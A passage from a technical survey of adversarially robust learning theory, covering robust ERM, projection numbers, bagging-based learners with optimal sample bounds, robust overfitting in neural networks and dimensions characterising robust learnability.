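For each w, the points yx that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, the part of the input space on one side of a flat boundary. Half-spaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1, so D is at most n + 1. Linear classifiers of this form have d = n. For images with 784 pixels, d is 784 and D is at most 785 at any radius, so the adversary barely increases the bound on the sample size.

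D is also finite if d is finite and every perturbation set has at most k members. In that case, m examples have at most km possible alterations. By Sauer's lemma, H can label these points in at most (e·k·m/d)^d ways, and the labels determine all the robust losses. Shattering the m examples requires 2^m different patterns of loss, so m can be at most on the order of d·log k. For example, if d = 1 and k = 1,000, D is at most 13. Montasser credits Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022) with the corresponding sample bound for a single run of RERM. For some classes, no proper learner can avoid the factor log k.

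This covers digital images, but the bound is weak for them. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. At the standard ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the adversary can set each to as many as 17 values, so k can be as large as 17^3072, which makes log₂ k about 12,600.

### The projection number

Some proper learner may succeed even if D is infinite. Whether one does can depend on whether H contains good substitutes for the majority votes of its own classifiers. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) introduced a measure of this for ordinary learning, the projection number, in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*. It is the smallest integer k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of classifiers from H, repeats allowed, some member of H agrees with their majority vote on every input where fewer than a fraction 1/k of them dissent.

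Thresholds have projection number 2, because the majority vote of several thresholds is a threshold. Bousquet and colleagues showed that linear classifiers in n dimensions, with boundaries that need not pass through the origin, have projection number n + 2.

In a hard block, by contrast, the projection number is at least the number of classifiers, N. If all N vote, the majority is + everywhere, with exactly one classifier voting − at each private point. For any k below N, the substitute would have to output + at all the private points, and no member does. N grows without bound as m increases, from 3 at m = 1 to 3,003 at m = 5, so the combined class has an infinite projection number.

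Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that a finite projection number k is enough for proper robust learning in the realizable setting, whatever the perturbation map. The number of examples needed is at most of order

(k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner runs RERM on many random parts of the sample. It then takes the majority vote of the resulting classifiers and returns a member of H that agrees with the vote wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent. Suppose the learner is trained without one of the examples, and the classifier it returns mislabels some alteration z of that example. At least 1/k of the classifiers in the vote must have mislabelled z, or the returned classifier would have agreed with a correct majority there. But any RERM classifier trained with that example labels z correctly. Hanneke and Shaeiri used this contrast to show that at most about k·d·log k examples can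 cause such failures, however large the sample is. To make success very likely, the learner produces several candidates and keeps the one with the fewest robust errors on held-out examples.

A class can be properly learnable even though RERM fails on it. Adding the constant + classifier to a hard block reduces the projection number to 2 and leaves d at 1, so a proper learner succeeds. But RERM may return any classifier with no robust errors on the sample. If it breaks ties badly, it picks one of the original classifiers, and its expected robust risk on some distribution is still at least 1/4.

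The same can happen with linear classifiers in the plane if the perturbation sets are not norm balls. Suppose m examples have label + and each perturbation set is the same disc with tiny bumps on its edge. For each subset of the examples, choose a different direction and add a bump in that direction only to the discs of the examples in that subset. A line just outside the disc in that direction cuts through those bumps and touches none of the other sets. The classifier that outputs − beyond the line therefore fails on exactly that subset. This works for every m, so D is unbounded over such perturbation maps, and RERM has no guarantee that covers them all. But the projection number is 4 for any perturbation map, so Hanneke and Shaeiri's proper learner works.

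A finite projection number is sufficient for proper learning but not necessary. For example, if U(x) = {x}, ERM learns every class of finite VC dimension, including those with an infinite projection number. The guarantee for a finite projection number also does not require comparing the learner with a classifier that faces a stronger adversary. Proper learning is still impossible in general under that relaxation.

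### Robust overfitting in neural networks

Adversarially trained networks often have a much lower robust error on their training data than on new data. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that the robust error on new data can rise while training is still reducing it on the training data, a pattern they called robust overfitting. The table shows the percentage of test images on which an ℓ∞ attack succeeded, at the best point in training and at the end. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

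| Images | Radius | Best robust error | Final robust error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

In ordinary training, the test error usually keeps falling or levels off. Changing the size of the network did not prevent robust overfitting. The simplest remedy was early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that does best on held-out data. With early stopping, the original form of adversarial training matched TRADES, a newer method that had appeared much better (43.2% robust error against 43.4%). Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on the weights and several ways of modifying the training images. Used alone, none of these beat early stopping except adding unlabelled images, which gave unstable results but sometimes a better network.

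Generated images have since proved more effective. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on CIFAR-10 and added its output to the training data. Without generated images, accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, peaked at 54.4% and fell to 45.3% by the end of training. The drop was 6.9 percentage points with 50,000 generated images, 5.4 with 100,000, 0.8 with 200,000 and about zero with 500,000 or more. Peak accuracy also rose, to about 64% with a million or more.

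*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure mode of adversarial training. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe generated data as arguably the most effective remedy so far. Their best CIFAR-10 network used 50 million generated images and correctly classified 95.1% of unaltered test images and 72.0% under AutoAttack.

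Researchers do not agree on the cause. Many believe the training sets are too small. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) presents evidence that adversarial training learns hard examples mainly by memorising them, and that these examples become harder to learn as the adversary's budget grows. This is consistent with *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), which reports that robust overfitting is more severe at large radii than at 2/255. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists other explanations, based on the stability of the training algorithm and the complexity of the function a network must represent to be robust.

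Montasser sees the theorem about proper learners as a theoretical counterpart of robust overfitting. Both involve classifiers that withstand the adversary on the training sample but not on new examples, but robust overfitting is not evidence that proper learning fails for networks. Early stopping returns a network of the same architecture, so the class contains a better choice and a proper learner can find it. Training on generated images also returns a single network, and the generator learned from the same real images. These results show that fitting the training sample as closely as possible is a poor way to choose a network, which is a weaker conclusion than the theorem's.

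The effect of extra data is also inconclusive, because more examples would help on any single distribution in the hard blocks too. A more direct test would be to train several networks adversarially on random parts of the data and compare their majority vote with the best single network. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest combining networks like this, but leave open whether it would reduce robust overfitting.

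## How a majority vote restores learnability

In the hard blocks of the previous section, no two classifiers make an error at the same altered input, so a majority vote of three of them makes no errors. A weaker version holds for every class of finite VC dimension. A single RERM classifier may fail somewhere in many perturbation sets, but classifiers trained on different samples seldom make an error at the same point.

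### Many failures, few shared errors

The hard block for m = 5 has 15 inputs and 3,003 classifiers, each of which fails on 5 inputs. The distribution is uniform over 10 of the inputs. If the learner sees five different inputs, 252 classifiers have no robust errors on the sample. Suppose RERM picks one of these at random. On average, it fails on half of the five unseen inputs that can occur, so its expected robust risk is 0.25. But only one classifier is wrong at each private point, so RERM's choice is wrong at any particular point with probability at most 1/252, or about 0.4%.

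In symbols, let h_S be the classifier that RERM returns for the sample S. Its expected robust risk is the average over (x, y) and S of

sup over z in U(x) of 1[h_S(z) ≠ y].

Here the adversary chooses z after seeing h_S. If the adversary must instead choose one z for all samples, its chance of success, averaged over (x, y), is the average of

sup over z in U(x) of Pr_S[h_S(z) ≠ y].

The first average is at least 0.25 in the example, and the second is at most 0.004.

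Montasser proved in 2026 that the second average is always small in the realizable setting if m is large compared with d. An adversary who chooses z without seeing S uses a fixed replacement for each input, and the errors that members of H make at these replacements form a class of VC dimension at most d. RERM makes no such errors on its training examples, so the classical theory applies. The probability of drawing an example with some alteration that fools at least a fraction θ of the classifiers is at most of order d/(θ²m).

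A vote among classifiers trained on independent samples of size m would therefore have a small robust risk, but the learner has only one sample. It could divide the sample into separate parts and train one classifier on each. It would need on the order of d* parts for the vote to be reliable at every input at once, and each part would need on the order of d/ε examples. The total would be on the order of d·d*/ε examples, and d* can be exponential in d. The learners in the 2026 results avoid needing this many examples by training the classifiers on overlapping parts of the sample.

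### The compression learner of 2019

Montasser and colleagues had reached d·d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors, by a more complicated route in 2019. In the realizable setting, their learner has five steps:

1. Run RERM on every set of s training examples, where s is of order d.
2. Inflate the sample by adding every permitted alteration of every training example, with the original label.
3. Discretise the inflated sample, which may be infinite. Group together the altered inputs that exactly the same RERM classifiers get wrong, and keep one input from each group. By Sauer's lemma with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged, there are at most (e²m/d)^(d·d*) groups.
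4. Boost. Give every remaining input a weight, choose an RERM classifier whose weighted error is below 1/3, raise the relative weight of the inputs it gets wrong, and repeat. After of order d·d*·log(m/d) rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right at every input.
5. Thin the vote by keeping a random selection of order d* classifiers. With a suitable selection, the share of correct votes changes by less than 1/18 at every input, so the majority is still right.

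Step 4 needs a classifier with weighted error below 1/3, and one always exists. Suppose we draw s of the altered inputs at random according to their weights. By the classical theory, with positive probability, every classifier in H that is right on all s of them has weighted error below 1/3. Each drawn input comes from some training example, and RERM trained on those examples gets all of their alterations right, so for some draw it returns a classifier with weighted error below 1/3.

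The final vote makes no robust errors on the sample, but the learner also needs a guarantee for new examples. This comes from a compression argument. One can reconstruct the whole vote from k training examples, where k is of order d·d*. For any fixed choice of k examples, the other m − k serve as a fresh test. A classifier with robust risk above ε passes this test with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−k). There are at most m^k choices, so with probability at least 1 − δ the robust risk is at most

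(k·ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − k).

For the table of 1,023 classifiers in the first section, d is 9 and d* is 1,023. With k = d·d* = 9,207, ignoring the constant factor, this formula gives a sample size of about 2.7 million for a robust risk of 5%. The learner also makes on the order of m^d calls to RERM, and the boosting takes time on the order of m^(d·d*). Montasser and colleagues did not consider this learner practical. They asked whether a sample size linear in d was possible and suggested that researchers look at bagging and other ensemble methods.

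### Bagging

Bagging (bootstrap aggregating), which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same learner on many random resamples of the data and combines the results by a vote. In August 2026 Montasser proved that bagging RERM classifiers gives a sample size linear in d.

His learner repeats three steps N times. It picks a number t at random between m/4 and m − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t examples in the sample, and runs RERM on them. It then outputs the majority vote of the N classifiers. In the realizable setting, N of order d* + log(1/δ) is enough for the vote to have a robust risk of order

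(d + log(1/δ))/m

with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size is therefore of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, which is the optimal rate for ordinary learning. The dual dimension now affects only the number of RERM calls.

The proof compares resamples of m − 1 draws from all m examples with those that omit one particular example. A resample omits that example with probability (1 − 1/m)^(m−1), which is above 1/e, or about 37%. If the bagged vote trained on the other m − 1 examples is wrong at some alteration z of the omitted one, then at least half of the classifiers trained without that example are wrong at z. These make up more than 1/e of the classifiers from the full sample, so more than 18% of all the full-sample classifiers are wrong at z. Applying the bound on shared errors to a random draw from the m examples shows that at most on the order of d of them can have such an alteration.

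Montasser's learner also takes much less computation than the 2019 one. Apart from the RERM calls, it runs in time of order d*·m. The calls can run in parallel because no resample depends on an earlier classifier, whereas each round of boosting depends on the previous rounds. If RERM can be solved efficiently for a class, then that class can be robustly learned efficiently in the realizable setting, at least when d* is not too large.

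### Binomial bagging

In a September 2026 paper, Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same bound, along with an optimal bound for the agnostic setting. They say that the main technical ideas came out of a long exchange with two AI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5. Montasser also used AI models in developing his proofs.

Binomial bagging keeps each training example with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and runs RERM on the kept examples. The exact version runs RERM on each of the 2^m subsets of the sample and outputs + wherever at least half of the resulting classifiers do.

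Take the smallest hard block, whose three classifiers each fail on a different one of the inputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Suppose the sample contains 0.2 and 0.5, and RERM returns the first classifier in this order that has no robust errors on the examples it receives:

| Examples kept | Input on which the returned classifier fails |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.8 |

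At the private point near 0.2, two of the four classifiers output − and two output +, and the tie goes to +. At every other private point, only one classifier outputs −. The vote is therefore + everywhere. Both errors near 0.2 come from subsets that omit 0.2, and the proof depends on this pattern.

### The leave-one-out proof

Take any sample of m examples on which some member of H has no robust errors. For each example i, train binomial bagging on the other m − 1 examples and check whether the vote withstands the adversary on example i. Let q be the number of examples on which it fails. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that

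q ≤ 60d,

however large m is.

For each of the q failures, we choose one alteration z_i, called a witness, at which the vote is wrong. When example i is left out, the voters are the classifiers produced by the subsets that omit i, which are half of the 2^m subsets of the sample. At least half of these classifiers are wrong at z_i, so at least a quarter of all 2^m subsets produce a classifier that is wrong there.

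Averaged over all subsets, the number of witnesses at which a classifier is wrong is therefore at least q/4. A subset is bad if its classifier is wrong at q/5 or more of the witnesses. If the fraction of bad subsets is p, the average is at most p·q + (1 − p)·q/5, because no classifier is wrong at more than q witnesses. This bound reaches q/4 only if p is at least 1/16, so at least 2^m/16 subsets are bad.

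The next step counts patterns of errors. The witnesses are q fixed points with fixed labels, so by Sauer's lemma members of H can produce at most (e·q/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on them (for q ≥ d). There are at least 2^m/16 bad subsets and at most this many patterns, so some pattern with q/5 or more errors comes from at least

2^m / (16·(e·q/d)^d)

different subsets.

But a subset that contains example i cannot produce an error at z_i, since RERM makes no robust errors on the examples it receives. Every subset that produces this pattern must therefore omit all of the examples at whose witnesses the pattern has an error. There are at least q/5 of these, which leaves at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets. Comparing the two counts gives

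2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(e·q/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially. At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16·163^d, so the inequality fails there, and it fails for every larger q too. This proves the bound. (The constant is not tight. For d = 1, using the exact count q + 1 in Sauer's lemma gives q ≤ 48.)

The vote is essential because it gives each example a single witness. Without it, two classifiers that fail on the same example may fail on different alterations of it, so there would be no fixed set of q points to which Sauer's lemma applies.

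The m examples are independent draws from D, so leaving out a random one and testing on it is the same as testing on a new example. The expected robust risk after m − 1 examples is therefore at most 60d/m. The combined class on which every proper learner fails has d = 1, so about 1,200 examples are enough for an expected robust risk of 5%.

### From the average to high probability

A low expected risk still allows occasional samples that lead to a bad classifier. To rule these out with probability 1 − δ, both papers use a technique that Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy introduced for ordinary learning in 2023.

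For every t from about m/4 to m − 1, the learner trains a vote f_t by binomial bagging on the first t examples. Example t + 1 is not used to train f_t, so it can serve as a test. Since the examples are in random order, each of the first t + 1 is equally likely to come last. By the leave-one-out bound, f_t therefore fails the test with probability at most 60d/(t + 1). Adding these bounds over all t gives at most about 60d·ln 4, or 83d, expected failures, which does not grow with m.

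Concentration inequalities then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of the robust risks of the f_t is O(d + log(1/δ)). There are about 3m/4 of the f_t, so their average robust risk is O((d + log(1/δ))/m). The learner outputs their majority vote. If this vote is wrong at some alteration of an example, at least half of the f_t are wrong at the same alteration, so the robust risk of the vote is at most twice the average.

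Running RERM on every subset is impossible in practice. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that randomly selecting on the order of d* + log(m/δ) subsets for each t gives the same guarantee. Montasser's learner needs fewer calls in total because it also picks t at random.

### The agnostic setting

If no member of H has zero robust risk, a classifier may be wrong on an example it was trained on, so the last step of the leave-one-out proof fails. A majority vote is also too inaccurate. Suppose that, at the worst alteration of each example, an average of 10% of the votes are wrong. The majority vote could then be wrong on 20% of examples, because it is wrong wherever at least half the votes are.

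Hanneke and Shaeiri keep the share of + votes as a score instead of rounding it at 1/2. Their learner uses the first two thirds of the sample to average these scores over many values of t, and the last third to choose the threshold with the fewest robust errors. It outputs + wherever the average score reaches that threshold. A good threshold exists because a threshold picked at random between 0 and 1 would give a robust error on an example with probability equal to the share of wrong votes at its worst alteration. In the case above, some threshold therefore has a robust risk of at most 10%.

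The rest of the proof bounds the share of wrong votes by comparing the examples that a random subset keeps with those it omits. On the examples it keeps, RERM does at least as well as the best member of H for the full sample. At fixed witnesses, the expected number of errors on omitted examples can exceed the number on kept ones by at most of order √(dm). A refinement that ignores small shares of wrong votes gives the final bound. If R* is the lowest robust risk in H, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's robust risk exceeds R* by at most a constant times

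√(R*·(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m.

When R* = 0, this is the realizable rate. For any R*, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples suffice, which is the optimal agnostic rate for ordinary learning. If R* is at most ε, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples still suffice. The learner does not need d or R* as input.

Montasser's agnostic result uses a reduction from the 2019 paper. The learner finds the largest subset of the sample on which some member of H makes no robust errors, then boosts the realizable learner on that subset. The resulting bound has an extra factor of log² m on d.

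### How many RERM calls are necessary

In ordinary learning, a vote among three ERM classifiers is enough for the optimal rate. Montasser proved that in robust learning, no fixed number of RERM calls is enough for every class if the learner can access the class only through RERM. For every d and every sample size m, there are classes of VC dimension d, with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1, on which any learner that makes at most d* − 1 calls can have robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, even though some member of the class has zero robust risk.

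For d = 1, d* is 3, so the learner may make two calls. In Montasser's class, at most one classifier is wrong at any point that the adversary can use. A majority vote of any three different members is therefore always right. But suppose the learner has only two of them, h1 and h2. Some pairs of points, u and v, then look like this:

| Point | Correct label | h1 | h2 | All other classifiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
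| u | + | − | + | + |
| v | − | − | + | − |

The two classifiers give the same labels at u as at v, so they do not help the learner tell the points apart, but any third classifier would. For larger d, d* − 1 classifiers likewise fail to distinguish two points with different correct labels. The learner can split the classifiers into two equal halves, and there is a point with correct label + where exactly the first half is wrong and a point with correct label − where exactly the second half is wrong. Every classifier therefore gives these two points the same label.

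The training sample does not help either. Montasser divides the inputs into many blocks and shuffles the points in each block separately, so seeing one block does not reveal which point is u in another. RERM's tie-breaking could in principle reveal these points, but each call returns only one classifier from a finite list, which carries too little information to identify u in every block. The learner also has almost no chance of receiving the one perfect classifier, because very many others have no robust errors on the sample. Each of those others fails on a new example with probability close to 1.

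The class in the theorem depends on the number of examples, m. For d = 1 it has 3,000^(m+1) members, which is about 10^351 for 100 examples. On any one of these classes, a learner with enough examples could eliminate every wrong classifier and succeed with a single call. So no fixed number of examples makes up for the missing calls on all classes of VC dimension d, but the theorem does not give a single class that stays unlearnable however many examples the learner has. It also does not cover learners that know the class and can use it in other ways. For linear classifiers, d* equals d, so bagging needs only on the order of d calls.

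### No additional statistical cost

Hanneke and Shaeiri summarise their result by saying that robustness has "no additional distribution-free statistical cost". "Distribution-free" means the guarantee must hold for every distribution, so the comparison is between two worst cases. Up to a constant factor, the number of examples that suffices for robust learning with every distribution and every perturbation map is the number that ordinary learning needs for every distribution.

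This analysis counts only the examples the learner needs, not its computation. The learner must know U and run RERM exactly, possibly a great many times, and even one run may be computationally intractable. The learner must also be free to output a vote, because no finite number of examples is enough for a proper learner to learn robustly on the hard blocks.

In the agnostic setting, the theorem guarantees a robust risk close to the lowest in H, which may be high, so it does not imply that robust classifiers are as accurate as ordinary ones. In the uniform threshold example, ordinary learning can approach an error rate of zero, while the lowest possible robust risk is 0.2.

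### Distributions on which robustness needs more data

A well-known earlier result seems to contradict the new theorem. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied inputs with n coordinates and two equally common labels. Inputs with label + are normally distributed around a vector θ and those with label − around −θ, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The learner does not know θ, whose length is about √n. The standard deviation σ is at most a small constant times n^(1/4).

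One example is enough for an ordinary error rate of 1%. The learner uses y·x as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are a very noisy estimate of θ, but the noise mostly cancels when the classifier adds up n coordinates. If an adversary can change every coordinate by up to ρ, where ρ is at most 1/4 and not too close to zero, the learner can get a robust risk of 1% by averaging y·x over a sample whose size is of order ρ²√n. No learner can do much better. If σ is of order n^(1/4) and θ is random, any learner with fewer than order ρ²√n/log n examples has an expected robust risk of at least (1 − 1/n)/2, which is almost as bad as guessing.

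The lower bound holds because a small sample gives little information about θ. The best estimate of θ from the sample has coordinates of typical size √m/σ. If they are all smaller than ρ, the adversary can subtract the estimate from inputs with label + and add it to inputs with label −. Both kinds of input then have the same distribution given the sample.

For example, suppose that n is 100 million, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, σ is 50 and ρ is 0.25. Training on one example gives an ordinary error rate of about 0.003%, but the averaging classifier needs about 120 examples for a robust risk of 1%. When n is 10,000 and σ is 5, it needs three. The gap between the two sample sizes grows with √n, but it is modest at the size of typical images.

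The two results are consistent because the Gaussian problem is far easier than the worst case. Linear classifiers through the origin have VC dimension n, so a guarantee that holds for every distribution requires of order n/ε examples, with or without an adversary. Robustness raises the number of examples needed on the Gaussian distribution from 1 to 120, which is still tiny compared with n/ε when n = 100 million. Montasser and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the Gaussian result is specific to one family of distributions. Statements that robust learning can require significantly more labelled data, such as the one in *Does Order Matter*, are still correct for particular distributions.

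*Robust Alignment* (2026) proves that on the order of √n additional unlabelled examples can close the gap in the Gaussian model.

The size of the gap also depends on which classifiers the learner may use. In a second model, Schmidt and colleagues made every coordinate 1 or −1, with a slight bias that depends on the label. As before, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but linear classifiers need many more for robustness. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1, however, undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs no more data for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is comparatively easy on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. When they added a rounding step to their networks, the networks needed far fewer MNIST images to become robust.

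On the SVHN dataset of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did. This is evidence that real image collections resemble the Gaussian model in at least one respect. But the experiment tested single networks trained adversarially, so it does not show how much data the best possible learner would need.

### Votes among real networks

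Nobody appears to have tested whether either form of bagging improves adversarially trained networks, and the closest experiments differ from the theory in important ways.

*Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) found that a vote among adversarially trained networks had higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the individual networks. But it selected the voters from a pool of existing models instead of training them on random parts of the data. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) trained eight networks independently on CIFAR-10, each with a robust accuracy of about 62%. Combining them improved robustness by less than 3%. However, this ensemble picks one network at random for each input rather than taking a vote, so a correct majority cannot outvote a network that is wrong.

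More recent methods often train the networks together. In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) give more weight in training to examples on which the networks disagree. This may work well, but the networks then lose the independence given the sample that they have in both bagging proofs.

The most favourable numbers come from *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), which studies network intrusion detection systems. Attacks succeeded 56% of the time against ordinary models, 25% against adversarially trained ones and 3% against an ensemble with adversarial training. These were transfer attacks, which an attacker prepares against one model and then uses on another. The theory sets a much harder test, because its perturbation sets allow an adversary who knows the final majority-vote classifier and searches for an input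 that fools it.

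## Which combinations of class and perturbation set can be learned

The optimal rates for bagging depend only on the VC dimension d, and they hold for every perturbation map. For a particular map, a learner may need far fewer examples. Some classes with infinite VC dimension are robustly learnable, although they are not learnable in the ordinary sense.

In an extreme example from Montasser and colleagues (2019), the input space is infinite, H contains every possible classifier, and U(x) is the whole space for every x. Only constant classifiers can withstand this adversary. If the distribution is robustly realizable, all examples therefore have the same label, and the learner needs only one example to identify the correct constant classifier. In the agnostic setting, the learner only has to determine which label is more common, which takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² examples.

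Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, add a more natural example. Inputs have infinitely many features, H contains the linear classifiers through the origin, and the adversary may change all but p of the features arbitrarily. If a classifier gives any weight to a feature the adversary controls, the adversary can give the score either sign. A classifier with zero robust risk must therefore use only the p protected features. The learner can ignore the others, so on the order of p examples are enough for any fixed ε and δ.

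A finite VC dimension is thus sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. Any necessary and sufficient condition must depend on H and U together.

### Labelling whole perturbation sets

One candidate is the whole-set dimension, the largest number of inputs such that, for each assignment of + and − to them, some classifier in H gives every member of U(x) the label assigned to x. This dimension is a lower bound on the difficulty of robust learning, because robust learning on such inputs is at least as hard as ordinary learning on a shattered set of the same size. It is 1 with the all-powerful adversary.

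For linear classifiers and Euclidean balls of radius γ, the whole-set dimension equals the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every way with a margin of γ. If all inputs have length at most R, this dimension is at most R²/γ², however many features there are. Suppose that k inputs can be labelled in every way with this margin. Then for any labels y_i = ±1, there is a weight vector w of length 1 with y_i·(w·x_i) ≥ γ for every i. Adding these inequalities shows that the sum of the vectors y_i·x_i has length at least kγ. If the labels are random, the average squared length of this sum is at most kR², so some labelling gives a squared length of at most kR². Therefore k²γ² ≤ kR², which gives k ≤ R²/γ². For R = 1 and γ = 0.1, k is at most 100.

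A finite whole-set dimension does not guarantee learnability. Montasser and colleagues constructed a pair (H, U) for which this dimension is 0 but no learner succeeds. A version of their construction uses the real line and an adversary who can move inputs by up to 0.1. The perturbation sets of 0.1 and 0.3 are the intervals from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.2 to 0.4, which touch at 0.2. Every classifier in H labels the rest of the left interval + and the rest of the right interval −, but may output either label at 0.2. The same pattern repeats at 1.1 and 1.3, at 2.1 and 2.3, and so on. H contains a classifier for every combination of labels at the touching points, and all its classifiers output + outside these intervals. No perturbation set is entirely + under one classifier and entirely − under another, so the whole-set dimension is 0.

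A coin toss for each of 2m of these pairs decides whether the distribution includes the left input with label + or the right input with label −. Some classifier in H has zero robust loss on all 2m examples. But as with a shattered set in ordinary learning, a sample of m examples leaves at least half of the pairs unseen, and the learner can only guess the label when the adversary moves an input from one of those pairs to its touching point. The expected robust risk is therefore at least 1/4 for every m. Without an adversary there would be nothing to learn, because all classifiers in H label the unaltered inputs correctly.

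### The robust shattering dimension

In this example, H can label the touching points in every way, and each touching point is within reach of two inputs with opposite labels. The robust shattering dimension, also from the 2019 paper, generalises this. H robustly shatters the points z_1, …, z_k if there are inputs a_1, …, a_k and b_1, …, b_k such that

- each z_i belongs to both U(a_i) and U(b_i), and
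- for every assignment of labels to the k points, some classifier in H outputs + on all of U(a_i) wherever z_i has label +, and − on all of U(b_i) wherever z_i has label −.

The robust shattering dimension s is the largest such k. It is at least the whole-set dimension and at most d, and it equals d when U(x) = {x}. It is infinite for the touching intervals and 1 for the all-powerful adversary. The coin-toss argument applies to any set of robustly shattered points, so robust learning needs at least on the order of (s + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting and (s + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting.

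Linear classifiers can also have a much larger robust shattering dimension than whole-set dimension. Let γ = 0.1, and let v, e_1, …, e_k be perpendicular vectors of length 1. Take z_i = 0.1·e_i, a_i = z_i + 0.1·v and b_i = z_i − 0.1·v. A classifier whose weight vector is v with a slight tilt towards or away from each e_i can give the z_i any labels. If the total tilt is η, its margin on the relevant a_i or b_i is

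0.1·√(1 − η²) + 0.1·η/√k,

which exceeds 0.1 when η is below 1/√k. Linear classifiers with k + 1 features therefore robustly shatter k points, and the number of examples needed grows with the number of features. The whole-set dimension stays at or below 100 if inputs have length at most 1.

The whole-set dimension does determine how many labels a learner needs if it also has unlabelled data. In the touching-interval example, the learner needs no labels, because every classifier in H agrees on the unaltered inputs. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) proves a general result for the realizable setting. If the whole-set dimension is w, then (w + log(1/δ))/ε labelled examples suffice, up to constant and logarithmic factors, provided the learner also has about as many unlabelled examples as an ordinary robust learner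 would need labelled ones.

The learner uses the labelled examples to find a classifier with low 0-1 risk, labels the remaining data with it, and runs a robust learner on the result. Even if d is infinite, the first step needs few labels because the distribution is robustly realizable. In the agnostic setting, a similar method achieves a robust risk of at most 3R* + ε, where R* is the lowest robust risk in H. Reducing this bound to R* + ε still requires on the order of s/ε² labelled examples.

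In 2019 it was an open question whether a finite s is enough for robust learning without unlabelled data. Montasser and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that it is not, and that the number of examples needed can grow without limit while s stays bounded. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024), in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, reported that the conjecture was still unresolved. They defined a version of s for learning by computable procedures and proved that a finite value is necessary for such learning but not sufficient. This is only indirect evidence for the conjecture, because the computability requirement may itself be why a finite value is not sufficient. Nobody appears to have settled the question since.

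### Why the learner must know U away from its training data

The 2022 paper gives a necessary and sufficient condition for robust learnability, using a learner that uses the whole perturbation map. RERM, adversarial training and the bagging learners use only the perturbation sets of their training examples. Montasser and colleagues call such learners local and proved that they can fail on otherwise trivial problems.

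The example has infinitely many groups of three inputs. In each group, every classifier in H outputs + on the first input and − on the second, but may output either label on the third. The adversary can turn exactly one of the first two inputs into the third, chosen by a separate coin toss for each group. A learner that knows U can label the third input correctly without any data, by checking which of the other two can become it. A local learner has to guess in every group it has not seen. For any sample size, some outcome of the coin tosses gives it an expected robust risk of at least 1/6. This does not contradict the guarantees for bagging, because H allows every labelling of the third inputs and so has infinite VC dimension.

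### The global one-inclusion graph

The global one-inclusion graph extends a graph that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced for ordinary learning in 1994. Its vertices are all the datasets of n labelled examples on which some classifier in H has no robust errors. An edge joins two datasets if they share n − 1 examples and their remaining examples have opposite labels and overlapping perturbation sets, with a separate edge for each altered input z in the overlap. A learner given the n − 1 shared examples and z cannot determine which of the two datasets is the real one.

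For n = 2, the first two pairs of touching intervals give four datasets that form a square. Each contains either (0.1, +) or (0.3, −), and either (1.1, +) or (1.3, −). Two of the edges carry z = 0.2 and the other two carry z = 1.2. An orientation gives each edge a direction, and the learner outputs the label from the dataset that the edge points to. If the edges point around the square in a circle, the learner behaves as follows:

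| Training example | Altered input | Edge points to the dataset with | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1.1, +) | 0.2 | (0.3, −) | − |
| (1.3, −) | 0.2 | (0.1, +) | + |
| (0.3, −) | 1.2 | (1.3, −) | − |
| (0.1, +) | 1.2 | (1.1, +) | + |

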